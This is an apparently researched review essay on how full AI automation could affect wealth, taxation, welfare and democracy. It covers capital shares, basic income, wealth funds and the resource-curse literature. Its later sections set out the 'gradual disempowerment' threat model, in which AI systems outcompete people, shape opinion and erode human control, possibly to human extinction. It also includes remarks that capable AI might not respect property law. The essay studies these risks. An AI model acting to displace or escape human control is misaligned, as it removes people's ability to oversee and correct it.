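Poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years. They have plenty of workers who could produce far more with modern equipment, so importing machines and know-how raises their output quickly. If machines no longer need workers, poor countries lose this advantage. Trammell and Patel expect that each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with. Countries with oil or minerals might do better, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources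 in poor countries (about half in South Africa).

A country that imports its AI could lose ownership of much of its capital. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models such a country, which pays foreign AI companies a licence fee worth about an eighth of its output every year. Foreigners gradually come to own about 70 per cent of its capital, or nearly all of it if the fees grow as automation spreads. These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but if foreigners receive the profits and reinvest them, they end up owning the country's capital. A tax on residents' wealth would not reach these foreign owners, so the government would have to tax AI revenue inside the country or the licence fees as they leave.

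Poor countries could also fall behind because governments support only their own citizens. A basic income in the United States would not help people in Malawi unless American voters chose to include them. A rich and peaceful world could therefore contain whole countries of economically redundant people with no claim to tax-funded support.

### Whether owners' share reaches 100 per cent, and whether people remain the owners

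Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that the forecast's end point, where labour's share of income reaches zero, requires narrow conditions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or owners must go on accumulating capital for ever. Owners will keep accumulating only if each new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value, plus the 3 to 5 per cent a year that savers want in return for delaying their spending. Albrecht thinks AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 per cent of its value a year as better models come out. Each new machine would then have to earn at least 33 per cent a year, however many machines there already were. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 per cent.

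The point about hardware isn't very convincing. A chip loses value quickly because next year's chip does more for the same money. While chips keep improving, each dollar that owners reinvest buys more computing power than the last, and if progress stops, chips stop going out of date. Albrecht's point that land or energy could run short is more convincing, but the income would then go to the owners of land and energy, which doesn't help people who own neither. Even a capital share of 75 per cent would cut labour's share to less than half of what it has been.

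In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi agrees that extreme inequality follows from the assumptions but thinks they are absurd. The assumptions are that people will remain the main owners of capital, that they will stay in control of their investments although AI is much cleverer than they are, and that their property will be respected indefinitely. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Zvi also quotes Ben Thompson, who replied to the essay in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* and finds it odd that such capable AI would still obey the property laws of 2025.

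These are strong objections to the forecast that families will own galaxies, but they matter less for the first decades of mass automation, when people would probably still run the courts, police and companies. Even if property rights lasted only 30 years after wages collapsed, people without property would need another source of income during those years.

### Laine's forecast of a society in which nobody rises

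Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, accepts that governments might pay everyone a comfortable basic income. But he still expects capital to matter more after AGI than it does now, because money will buy results much more reliably.

Rich people today often struggle to hire the talent they need. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX is now far ahead. Gifted people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about their own projects than about pay. Advanced AI would remove these obstacles, since a company could run as many copies of a brilliant AI researcher as its computing budget allowed and assign them to any project. An investor who now has to find and back a talented founder could instead start hundreds of companies run by AI.

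Most people who rise from nothing do it by being unusually good at some kind of work. Laine expects this route to close in business and science and to narrow almost everywhere else, perhaps least in politics. People who had capital at the transition to advanced AI would then keep their lead permanently. He doubts that governments would deliberately redistribute wealth, and cites the history book *The Great Leveler*, which attributes past large falls in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics.

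Laine is probably right that social mobility would suffer. If everyone can hire equally good AI, the person who can pay for the most of it usually wins. His historical argument is weaker, because nearly every government has had to worry that high taxes would discourage people from working and starting companies. Trammell and Patel point out that this worry largely disappears once machines do the work. They also note that people find inherited wealth harder to defend than earned income. So redistribution should become easier after full automation, provided democracy lasts.

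### How cheap it could become to support everyone

A government that paid everybody a quarter of today's average income would spend a quarter of national income now, but 2.5 per cent if output per person grew tenfold. That growth would take 14 years at the 18 per cent annual rate that Korinek and Suh's model produces after AGI, and 116 years at 2 per cent.

Taxing land and other natural resources might by itself raise enough to support everyone. Trammell and Patel dismiss such taxes as a cure for inequality, because the taxes can't raise more than the roughly 5 per cent of income that natural resources earn. But if world output per person grew twentyfold, that 5 per cent, divided equally, would give each person as much as today's average world income. Owners could hardly escape the tax, because they cannot move land abroad.

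Private generosity could do it too, if growth were fast enough. Laine calculates that 1 per cent of American billionaires' wealth could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000 if that wealth doubled 16 times, making it roughly 70,000 times larger. That would take 67 years at 18 per cent a year, though Laine has in mind an economy that doubles every few months. If billionaires gave 10 per cent, and $50,000 per person was enough, it would take fewer than ten doublings.

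Zvi concludes that a very small tax could give everyone more material wealth than we can imagine. He would happily accept a world in which he and his family were a thousand times richer and never aged, even if other people owned galaxies. Patel would not, and thinks that inequality on that scale is hard to justify however well the poorest live. Zvi takes more seriously the objection that great wealth turns into political power. He cites the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires did not sway elections, pay bribes for pardons or buy up the news media, but can no longer say so.

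The arithmetic of the optimistic case is sound, but it depends on growth happening and on food staying affordable if machines compete with people for land and energy. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) also want a wealth tax and a basic income if AI causes mass unemployment. But they warn that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, and they would cap resource use. A society that limited its growth would have to redistribute a larger share of its income to give everyone the same level of support.

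Transfers also require someone willing to pay for them. Zvi observes that once people have neither capital nor leverage over those in power, supporting them is charity, even if the government calls it a benefit. Even governments that could afford this support might not continue it if they no longer needed their citizens.

### What to tax

Governments could not go on relying on taxes on work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive a formula for the largest share of national output that a tax on wages can raise:

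R = (1−a) / (1 + e(1−a))

Here a is capital's share of income, and e measures how strongly people cut their working hours when their take-home pay falls. If e is 0.5, the limit falls from 49 per cent of output when capital's share is 35 per cent to 5 per cent when it is 95 per cent.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption instead. A permanent 100 per cent tax on purchases halves what all existing savings and future wages can buy, so it falls on the rich as well. But it doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same tax rate whether they spend now or later. This approach works as long as people do most of the consuming. If AI systems come to use most of the output for their own purposes, governments would have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best rate is about 4 per cent of that capital each year, the rate at which people are thought to discount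 the future. Other plausible values give about 11 per cent.

Trammell and Patel prefer a steeply progressive tax on capital itself. They concede that it would slow growth more than it does today, because saving would drive growth. But a flat consumption tax lets owners keep accumulating wealth, and the power that comes with it, as long as they reinvest. A capital tax is therefore the better way to stop a few people from owning everything, although a consumption tax could give everybody an income with less harm to growth.

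In Wossnig's simulation, wealth taxes cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, while an income tax with a basic income hardly changes it. He allows for avoidance and for rich people moving wealth abroad, by about 2 per cent for each percentage point of tax. The result depends largely on how unequal he assumes investment returns to be.

Moving capital could become much easier than his 2 per cent suggests. Trammell and Patel note that owners can build their next machines in another country instead of shipping the ones they have. With a return of 5 per cent, a low-tax country would have twice as much of an investor's capital as a high-tax one after about a decade, and with a return of 100 per cent, within a year. Robot factories would not need a skilled workforce nearby either. Countries would therefore have to agree on a tax, which they have sometimes managed under pressure.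 The United States, for example, got Switzerland to give up bank secrecy by threatening a 30 per cent tax on payments to uncooperative banks. But a tax haven with many robots might soon become too powerful for such threats to work.

Albrecht adds that a capital tax can hurt the workers it is meant to help. If savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax, a 50 per cent tax rules out investments that earn less than 10 per cent before tax. Owners then build fewer machines, and people who still work with machines earn less. This harm is real while most people live on wages, but it hardly matters once they live on transfers. Even before then, as Zvi points out, the government can pay the revenue to the workers who lost out.

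Blocking automation would be worse than letting firms automate and sharing out the proceeds, because the government would have much less to share. In one scenario in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption, but low-skilled people with little wealth consume less. A tax high enough to prevent automation protects exposed workers' income, but it cuts total consumption by about 15 per cent and the capital stock by 39 per cent.

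### Payments that governments can stop and assets that people own

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka compare the main proposals in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a survey from September 2026. They expect AI software to become so abundant that it earns a shrinking share of income, while the computers and robots it needs stay scarce. Policies that share out the income from these machines would therefore work best in the long run. The effects below come from their survey, except those of the wealth fund, which they mention only in passing.

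| Policy | Effect on income inequality after full automation | What people hold | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income from taxes on capital, computing power or robots | Lower, if payments rise with owners' income | A benefit | A budget cut, or capital moving abroad |
| Basic income from selling permits to build robots and computers | Lower | A benefit | A government that keeps the money |
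| Basic income from taxes on consumption, land or energy | Somewhat lower | A benefit | A budget cut |
| Basic income from a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process | No lasting change | A benefit | A shrinking tax base |
| Public wealth fund | Depends on how much the fund owns | A share through the state | A government that diverts the fund |
| Universal basic capital | Lower | A personal stake in companies | Confiscation or dilution |

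A basic income needs a government willing to pay it every year. A hostile government could reduce recipients' share of national income without abolishing the payments, by letting them grow more slowly than the economy. Suppose the payments begin at a quarter of national income and rise by 2 per cent a year while the economy grows by 18 per cent. After 20 years, people receive about 50 per cent more than at the start, but their share of national income has fallen below 1.5 per cent. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for payments to lag behind the economy in this way.

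A public wealth fund owns shares in companies and can pay citizens dividends that don't depend on next year's taxes. Korinek and Lockwood describe it as insurance because it pays most when people need it most. If AI disappoints, the fund earns little, but people still have their wages. However, the state controls the fund, and a government that no longer cared about its citizens could spend the money on something else.

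Under universal basic capital, each person owns a stake. One proposal would make large firms hand over part of their stock market value to a fund that issues everybody equal "supershares". A government would have to be willing to make the firms contribute at the start. After that, a government that wanted the money back would have to take property from millions of named owners, which is harder than reducing a benefit. AI companies could also promise to share exceptional profits under a "windfall clause". This wouldn't require a government unless a company broke its promise, in which case people would need a court willing to enforce it.

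Growiec and colleagues insist that nobody should be able to sell these stakes, or a few people would soon own most of them again. Someone who sold their stake in a bad year would have no wages to buy it back. The scheme also has to receive a share of all new capital. If people owned 10 per cent of the economy's capital through the scheme and spent everything it earned, while other owners reinvested enough for their capital to grow by 18 per cent a year, the scheme's share would fall to about 0.4 per cent after 20 years.

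However, the ban on selling would make people's stakes easier for a government to cancel. Large shareholders normally give small ones some protection, because a government that seizes anyone's shares frightens everyone who owns shares. Stakes that nobody can sell would be a separate legal class of property, so a government could cancel them without touching the shares of the rich. People would be safer if they received part of their stake as ordinary shares, even though some people would sell theirs.

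## Neglect by governments and firms that no longer need people

A government that could easily afford to support everyone might still decide not to. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies spend money on ordinary people mostly because it pays, and that it will stop paying once AI does the work. The name comes from the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. In political science, a rentier state is one funded mainly by such a resource rather than by taxes on its people's work.

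### Why spending on people pays

Drago and Laine think powerful organisations have two reasons to look after people. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can remove whoever is in charge, through elections or revolt. A government can't keep raising tax rates for ever, so to get more revenue it has to make its citizens more productive. It builds schools and roads, keeps the courts honest, and supports people who lose their jobs so that they dare to start a business. As citizens become richer and better educated, they can demand more from the government.

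Companies do something similar when they need scarce staff. Software firms in Silicon Valley have offered employees free restaurant meals and laundry. Doing laundry doesn't add much to revenue, but it may stop an engineer from joining a competitor.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine report that company taxes supplied only 11.5 per cent of government revenue in 2022 in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If AI companies came to earn most of a country's income, they would also pay most of its taxes, and teaching children to read would no longer add to government revenue. Some people reply that jobs such as teaching are safe because we will always want humans to do them. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well want human teachers, but the government would get no return from funding schools, and parents without wages couldn't pay for them.

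This could happen without anyone disliking the poor. School spending that once paid for itself would compete for money with power stations and data centres that still did. Governments might maintain it for years out of habit, then cut it whenever money was tight.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that governments pay only for what brings a return. Most pensioners have stopped working, yet rich countries spend heavily on them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites a finding that old-age poverty in the United States fell from 30 per cent in 1967 to 13 per cent in 2000, and that higher state pensions explain the whole fall. Pensioners aren't a perfect comparison, because they used to work and today's workers pay for them. But they vote, and their example shows that people who no longer produce anything can do well out of a state they help to control.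 The argument therefore depends heavily on the second reason governments look after people, which is that people can remove them from power.

### Who would buy what the machines make

An economy as a whole can do without ordinary customers, despite the common objection that companies need them and so could not let most people become penniless. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion worth of goods a year, and workers earn $60 billion of that and spend it on food, rent and clothes. Machines then replace the workers, and the owners receive the full $100 billion. They spend $10 billion on themselves and pay $20 billion in taxes, which the government spends on drones and data centres. They put the other $70 billion into new robots, mines and power stations. Everything produced still has a buyer, but bakeries and clothes shops close while robot makers and electricity companies expand.

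The change could be very rough, because a business such as a bakery cannot quickly switch to making robots. Drago and Laine expect companies to depend on ordinary customers for a short time, and then most firms that serve the public would gradually disappear. A café chain would become irrelevant, but landlords and energy companies could earn more than ever.

No company could profitably keep up consumer demand on its own by giving people money to spend. If a shop gives someone $100, it can get back at most that $100, and only by handing over goods. Companies might jointly support a basic income to maintain demand, but robot makers and mining companies would have little reason to join.

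Machines might keep making more machines even if hardly anyone enjoyed the result, because governments want territory and security, and rich people might want to settle Mars, excavate the oceans or simply enjoy themselves. In the extreme case that Drago and Laine describe, much of the economy runs in loops without human consumers. For example, a mining company might buy robots from a manufacturer, which buys electricity from a power company, which buys metal from the mining company. All three would have paying customers without selling anything to households.

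### Whether rivalry would stop governments from paying

A government that wanted to keep supporting its people might fear falling behind one that didn't. If it taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income, they would have less to invest than their foreign rivals. *The Intelligence Curse* draws here on *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, which argues that states can't freely choose their form of society because they have to compete with each other. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons gave power to a small elite of warriors in chariots. Iron could equip armies of ordinary men, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. In the industrial age, the strongest states have also needed educated and fairly free citizens. Drago and Laine consider this lucky and think AI could end it.

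How much a generous country would lose depends on whether its payments grow with its economy. In three hypothetical countries of equal size, capital earns 30 per cent a year and people do no work. Each country reinvests whatever it doesn't pay its citizens.

| What the government pays its citizens | Size of the economy after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 times the original | 190 times |
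| A fixed sum, equal to a quarter of income at the start | 11 times | 143 times |
| A quarter of income every year | 8 times | 58 times |

A country that keeps sharing a quarter of its income with its people falls far behind a rival that shares less. If it pays them a fixed sum instead, the rival never becomes more than a third larger, a lead of about 13 months. Competition is therefore a good reason to expect people's share of income to shrink, but a much weaker reason to expect governments to let them go hungry. Any competitive disadvantage from spending on citizens would also apply to owners who spend their profits on pleasure.

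Two things could make even the fixed sum expensive. A 13-month lead might decide a war if weapons were improving fast enough. And if demand from machines raised the price of land and energy, as Barnett expects in the long run, the same amount of food would cost the government more each year. Drago and Laine add that tensions between countries have risen while the world is richer than ever, so wealth hasn't made countries less competitive so far. That is true, but most of those countries have kept their welfare states.

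### Lords who no longer need peasants

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, starts from the fact that the rich have depended on everyone else. Feudal lords were brutal, but they specialised in violence and needed peasants to work the land, a steward to manage it, a clerk to keep the accounts, and a butcher and a blacksmith. In return they gave protection, and custom bound them to the people around them. Carvalho thinks that living and working among those people also created some fellow feeling, which AI could destroy by letting the rich live entirely apart.

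His best example is a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks, cleaners and gardeners. The government taxes the company's profits, the staff's wages and everyone's purchases. With advanced AI, the family could convert the factory to make robots, which would do the housework and grow food and cotton on the family's land. The family would live as well as before, but it would no longer buy or sell anything, so the government would have no market transactions to tax and measured national income would fall.

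A government could still tax the land and the robots, as governments already tax houses that nobody is selling. Few families could be fully self-sufficient, because robots need chips and metals from all over the world. Carvalho allows for this by suggesting that the richest might trade scarce resources only among themselves. A government could tax that trade too, if it were strong enough to inspect it.

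Carvalho differs from Drago and Laine, who imagine a government that grows rich on AI taxes and doesn't need its people. In his example, the government is poor because the owners have escaped its reach. Voters who still controlled a rich government could make it share the money, but controlling a poor one would help them much less.

Carvalho thinks an elite that needed neither workers nor their goodwill would have no incentive to pay for a basic income and might undo public education, health care and pensions. Most people could be "left for dead, or worse". He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome, and accepts that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. He also fears that people would lose their skills and retreat into virtual worlds, making them less likely to resist.

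Carvalho considers whether cheap AI would prevent this. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it looked more likely that anyone might one day run AGI on modest hardware. That would weaken the big AI companies, but he argues it would not restore the rich family's need for gardeners. He is right about that, though cheap AI might also let poor families grow their own food with robots if they had land.

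### Norway and the Congo

*The Intelligence Curse* compares two countries to show how much the effects of resource wealth can vary. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has more than $24 trillion in untapped minerals, but an estimated 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway has saved much of its oil income in a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. It ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education.

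Norway's government gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and the Congo's gets about a third from mining. Drago and Laine suggest that if other governments' revenue starts to resemble that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Congo, the intelligence curse is taking hold. But because Norway and the Congo depend on their resources to a similar degree, we cannot use this sign to predict whether people are about to be neglected.

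The Congo is also a poor example of a government that has no use for its people, because minerals still in the ground don't make anyone rich. The World Bank passage that Drago and Laine quote blames a long history of conflict, instability and authoritarian rule. Such conditions may themselves cause dependence on minerals, since a mine can keep operating in places where few other businesses would invest. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), from New York University's Development Research Institute, summarises work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argued that conflict and bad institutions make countries dependent on resources. They also found that countries with abundant resources had faster growth and better institutions.

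Norway had advantages that other countries can't easily copy. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had a capable civil service, little corruption and active news media.

### Whether oil makes rulers neglect people

If rulers neglect people whose work they don't need, oil discoveries should harm schools and health care. In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Smith (2013) tested this prediction on countries that were not resource-rich until they made major discoveries after 1950. Income per person rose and stayed higher, people became better educated and fewer babies died, but democratic institutions got worse.

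These results fit poorly with the intelligence curse. On average, new resource income made people healthier and better educated, even though rulers had less need to tax them. One explanation is that oil countries still needed workers, so families could benefit from growth and the state had reason to train clerks, nurses and engineers. But the results don't support a general rule that rulers with resource income stop caring whether children go to school.

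Many theorists of the rentier state expected rulers to use oil money to keep taxes low and buy people off with jobs and benefits, rather than neglect them. Only some rulers have done so. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog attribute the contrast between generous welfare in Oman and deprivation in Equatorial Guinea to the threats that their rulers faced.

The evidence that oil helps dictators stay in power is stronger. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews a literature of hundreds of studies and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. A later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2018), notes considerable disagreement about why. The reason matters here because a dictator who survives by handing out benefits is not neglecting people.

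The best-known challenge to the claim that dependence on oil and minerals undermines democracy is Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2008). They suspected that earlier studies had confused the effects of oil with other lasting differences between countries, so they compared each country with its own past. They found no sign that such dependence undermined democracy. Their 2011 version uses data going back to 1800.

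Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the answer depends on the period. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year until Mexico did in 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of those two centuries provide little evidence about oil's effect. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil became democracies more than twice as often. If we count only countries with at least $500 worth of oil per person as oil producers, the difference is fivefold. The political scientist Lall later used a better method for handling missing data and reached the same conclusion.

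Andersen and Ross trace the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the income from poorer countries' oil. During the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, and rulers then had enough money to fund patronage and do without taxes.

If they are right, it matters a great deal who gets the income from AI. A government that owned or heavily taxed its AI companies would resemble an oil state after the 1970s. If the companies kept the money, as in Carvalho's scenario, the government would be more like an oil state of the 1950s. Oil didn't stop countries from becoming democracies then, but their new voters had little control over the income. Countries that import AI could end up in the same position.

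### Whether voters would lose power they already have

Research on oil is more encouraging for people in rich countries, most of whom already live in democracies. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 to estimate separately how resource income affected dictatorships and democracies.

The effect was large for dictatorships. If a country like Saudi Arabia, where resources make up 35 per cent of the economy, had a 5 per cent chance of being a democracy in ten years, a permanent rise in the resource share to 38.5 per cent would reduce that chance to about 2.3 per cent. Wiens and colleagues found no appreciable effect on the survival of democracies. They suggest that voters in countries such as Norway, Canada and Britain could already monitor their governments and punish misconduct before the oil money arrived.

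Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They compared each of 12 developing countries with an artificial twin, made by blending other countries that had a similar earlier history but not the same oil shock. On average, the real countries ended up 8 per cent less democratic than their twins. Only India and Colombia had been highly democratic beforehand, and neither changed significantly.

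Drago and Laine rely on this study for their claim that established democracies escape the resource curse, but it supports the claim only weakly. The study looks at what happens after a country's oil discoveries peak, which can be long after the first find, and its sample does not include Norway or Britain. Masi and Ricciuti suspect that rulers tighten control when they see the remaining oil running out, a motive that rulers with AI would not have.

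Some of the twins are also hard to believe. Viet Nam's twin is made up mostly of Bulgaria, Mali, Jordan and Portugal, and it became democratic while Viet Nam did not. But Viet Nam's oil discoveries peaked in 1975, the year the Communists won the war, and their victory seems a better explanation for one-party rule than oil. Brazil's result changes from negative to positive if Portugal is left out.

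Still, other research supports the same conclusion. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found signs of a curse when they did not account for earlier institutions that favoured democracy. Guyana is a recent test because it already held elections when it found a huge amount of oil. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally changed the country's politics, though it is still early.

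I would therefore expect autocracies to be the first places where AI income harmed people's political prospects.

 China is one of the two leading AI powers, and its citizens have no national vote with which to claim a share.

The reassuring results for democracies come from countries that were much less dependent on oil than a fully automated country would be on AI. Wiens and colleagues put Norway in their low-dependence group, where resources average between 3 and 8 per cent of the economy. Every country in their high-dependence group, which starts at about 25 per cent, was an autocracy. Nobody has observed an established democracy that gets nearly all its income from a source that doesn't depend on its people.

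Voters could also lose influence while keeping the vote. Carvalho expects tax revenue from wages to collapse just as more people need support, so that governments have to make a deal with AI companies to pay for basic services. The companies would then have a say in what the government funds. They could also spend their profits on lobbying and political donations, or deny their best models to people who opposed them. An elected government would therefore have to worry more about offending a few taxpayers than about offending millions of voters.

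### Where AI differs from oil

Rulers of oil states know that their oil will run out. Saudi Arabia is trying to build up other industries, and *The Intelligence Curse* links this to its attempts to reform its treatment of women. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* follows 36 countries past their peak in production. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about nine percentage points relative to the trend. AI income would probably keep growing, so people could not count on it running out and their government needing them again.

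AI is less dangerous than oil in one respect, because software, unlike an oil field, can be copied. If good AI were cheap to run, no government or company could easily keep all the income from it. But the chips, power stations and land that AI needs are harder to copy, and their owners could still charge for them.

The biggest difference is that oil replaces only one source of revenue. Norway's government gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from elsewhere, and it needs Norwegians to collect the taxes, run the ministries and serve in the army. Even an oil-rich dictator needs people to pump the oil and guard the palace. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to take over this work too, and a government that no longer employed many people would have little to fear from citizens who refused to cooperate.

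## Gradual loss of human influence without an attack

Neglect benefits the officials and owners who keep the money, but people could also lose their influence without anybody planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen step by step as AI takes over people's roles in companies, governments and culture. The AI systems may follow instructions throughout, whereas the more familiar fear is that they will suddenly seize control.

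Kulveit and his co-authors presented a version of the argument, *Position*, at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in July 2025. CBS News covered the argument in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026), which quotes a researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem".

### The six claims

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, restates the argument as six claims:

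1. Large systems such as economies and governments roughly serve human interests today.
2. Voting and consumer demand help to keep them that way, and so does their reliance on human work and thinking.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on AI will serve people less well.
4. AI may outcompete people for important roles, partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, and this could make the systems serve people even less.
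5. If one system stops serving people, others are more likely to follow.
6. People could lose their influence permanently, and in the extreme case they could die out.

The claim that these systems serve people today means only that people have, on balance, become richer, more numerous and longer-lived, despite wars and pollution. Critics mostly dispute the later steps of the argument, especially the idea that everyone would lose influence, including the people who own AI companies and run governments.

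*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. They might still be numerous and prosperous, and still hold elections. By this definition, a country that lets AI run its power grid has not permanently lost control if it could train new engineers within a few years.

### Deliberate control and the protection of being needed

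People control institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, which Kulveit and colleagues call explicit mechanisms. They think people are also protected implicitly, because institutions cannot function without them.

Hospital patients, for example, can complain or vote for a party that promises shorter waits. The hospital also depends on nurses, who may refuse a dangerous order, tell a journalist about it or resign. This protects patients, although nobody designed it to. If machines replaced the nurses, patients would lose this protection even though they could still vote and complain.

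People would then have to rely entirely on deliberate control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Voters choose among a few parties every few years and can't check thousands of official decisions, and shoppers' influence depends on having money to spend.

An obvious objection is that modern economies already support many people who do no paid work. A commenter raised this under *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up post on the forum LessWrong. Another replied that workers care about people who don't work because they are often the workers' own parents and children. That is a good answer, but it makes replacing the workers more worrying, because an AI system running a pension office would have no relatives who draw pensions. Its developers could train it to treat pensioners well, and it might do so more reliably than a tired official, but someone would have to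 keep wanting it to.

### How people could lose influence over the economy

The loss of human influence would probably start with AI doing its job well. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a financial firm's AI trades better than human traders, so its competitors adopt AI too. Later, a company's board tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had a much better strategy. The directors still have all their legal powers, but using them to overrule the AI is now very expensive.

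Kulveit and colleagues expect people to fall behind AI even before it can do everything. A company can copy an AI system almost instantly, but raising and educating a worker takes about twenty years. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to make useless, which would make people fall behind sooner.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how generally capable AI could lead to job losses that leave people unable to afford basic needs. It notes that the development of capable AI may look like good news. Governments would therefore have to manage most of the risk after AI has begun spreading through the economy.

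Disempowerment is relative if people stay comfortable but lose their share of influence, and absolute if they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. If a family's income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, the family lives better, but its share of total income falls by 98 per cent. The family may not mind until it wants something that richer buyers also want, such as land.

### Culture and the state

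In this argument, culture means the beliefs, habits, stories and art that people pass on. Until now, every belief has needed people to spread it, so beliefs that ruined their followers tended to die out or lose to beliefs whose followers prospered. Once AI does the work, a society could take up ideas that leave its people idle, ill or childless and still outproduce its neighbours. Media companies could also use AI to make entertainment more addictive, and use what they learned to sway elections.

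In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, accepts the historical point but thinks people would still shape culture as its paying audience. Those who fell for harmful material would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. This check would probably work against the worst material, but it would be slow, because it can take decades to see which habits ruin a life, and AI could produce new temptations every day.

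In government, politicians may ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could become hard to undo. In its scenario, AI systems direct public money towards whatever is attracting attention, and human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so institutions cut back on it. Officials get out of practice, and eventually nobody is able to challenge the system's decisions. The paper's main cause is short-sighted policy, which seems too narrow. A far-sighted ministry might delegate just as much if AI made better decisions, and its officials would get out of practice too.

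### How a loss in one system weakens the others

People who are losing influence over the economy would naturally turn to the state for help. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing workers to spend some of that profit on lobbying and swaying public opinion. If they succeed, governments allow more automation, and the companies earn more to spend on the next campaign. Meanwhile, people have less money for campaigns of their own, and they may get most of their information from AI systems that those companies sell.

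State payments would replace lost wages but make people more dependent on the state. A worker who falls out with an employer can strike or look for another job, but someone who lives on a state benefit has only one payer and can't strike. If the state also gets its revenue from AI and uses machines as police and soldiers, it needs these people less, even though they now rely on it for their income. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that redistribution shifts the burden of serving people from the economy to the state, so people depend on the state continuing to serve them.

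*Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* describes a kind of shell game in which everybody who studies one system assumes that another, which they know less well, will solve the problem. For example, an economist might assume that the government will share out the income, while a political scientist might assume that voters will insist on it, without asking who will shape the voters' opinions.

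*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should start taxing AI before they lose their reason to care about citizens. Acting early makes sense, although a later government could repeal the tax or keep the money. To make people less dependent on yearly payments, Davidson suggests that the state give everyone money from AI taxes, legally require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Like universal basic capital, this would be harder for a hostile government to undo than benefit payments.

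### A household outbid for necessities

Absolute disempowerment could come through ordinary markets, if companies run by AI could pay more than people for the same land and energy. Suppose a household lives on a fixed $30,000 a year. It spends 30 per cent, or $9,000, on things that take a lot of land and energy, such as food, housing and heating. Their price rises by 10 per cent a year. To be generous, suppose that AI also makes everything else the household buys 10 per cent cheaper each year:

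| Year | Cost of the necessities | Cost of everything else | Total | Necessities as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9,000 | $21,000 | $30,000 | 30% |
| 5 | $14,500 | $12,400 | $26,900 | 48% |
| 9 | $21,200 | $8,100 | $29,400 | 71% |
| 13 | $31,100 | $5,300 | $36,400 | 104% |

For nine years, the household can afford everything it bought at the start, usually with money left over. Four years later, its entire income does not cover necessities. A government that tracked only the overall cost of living would see it fall at first and have little warning of the shortfall.

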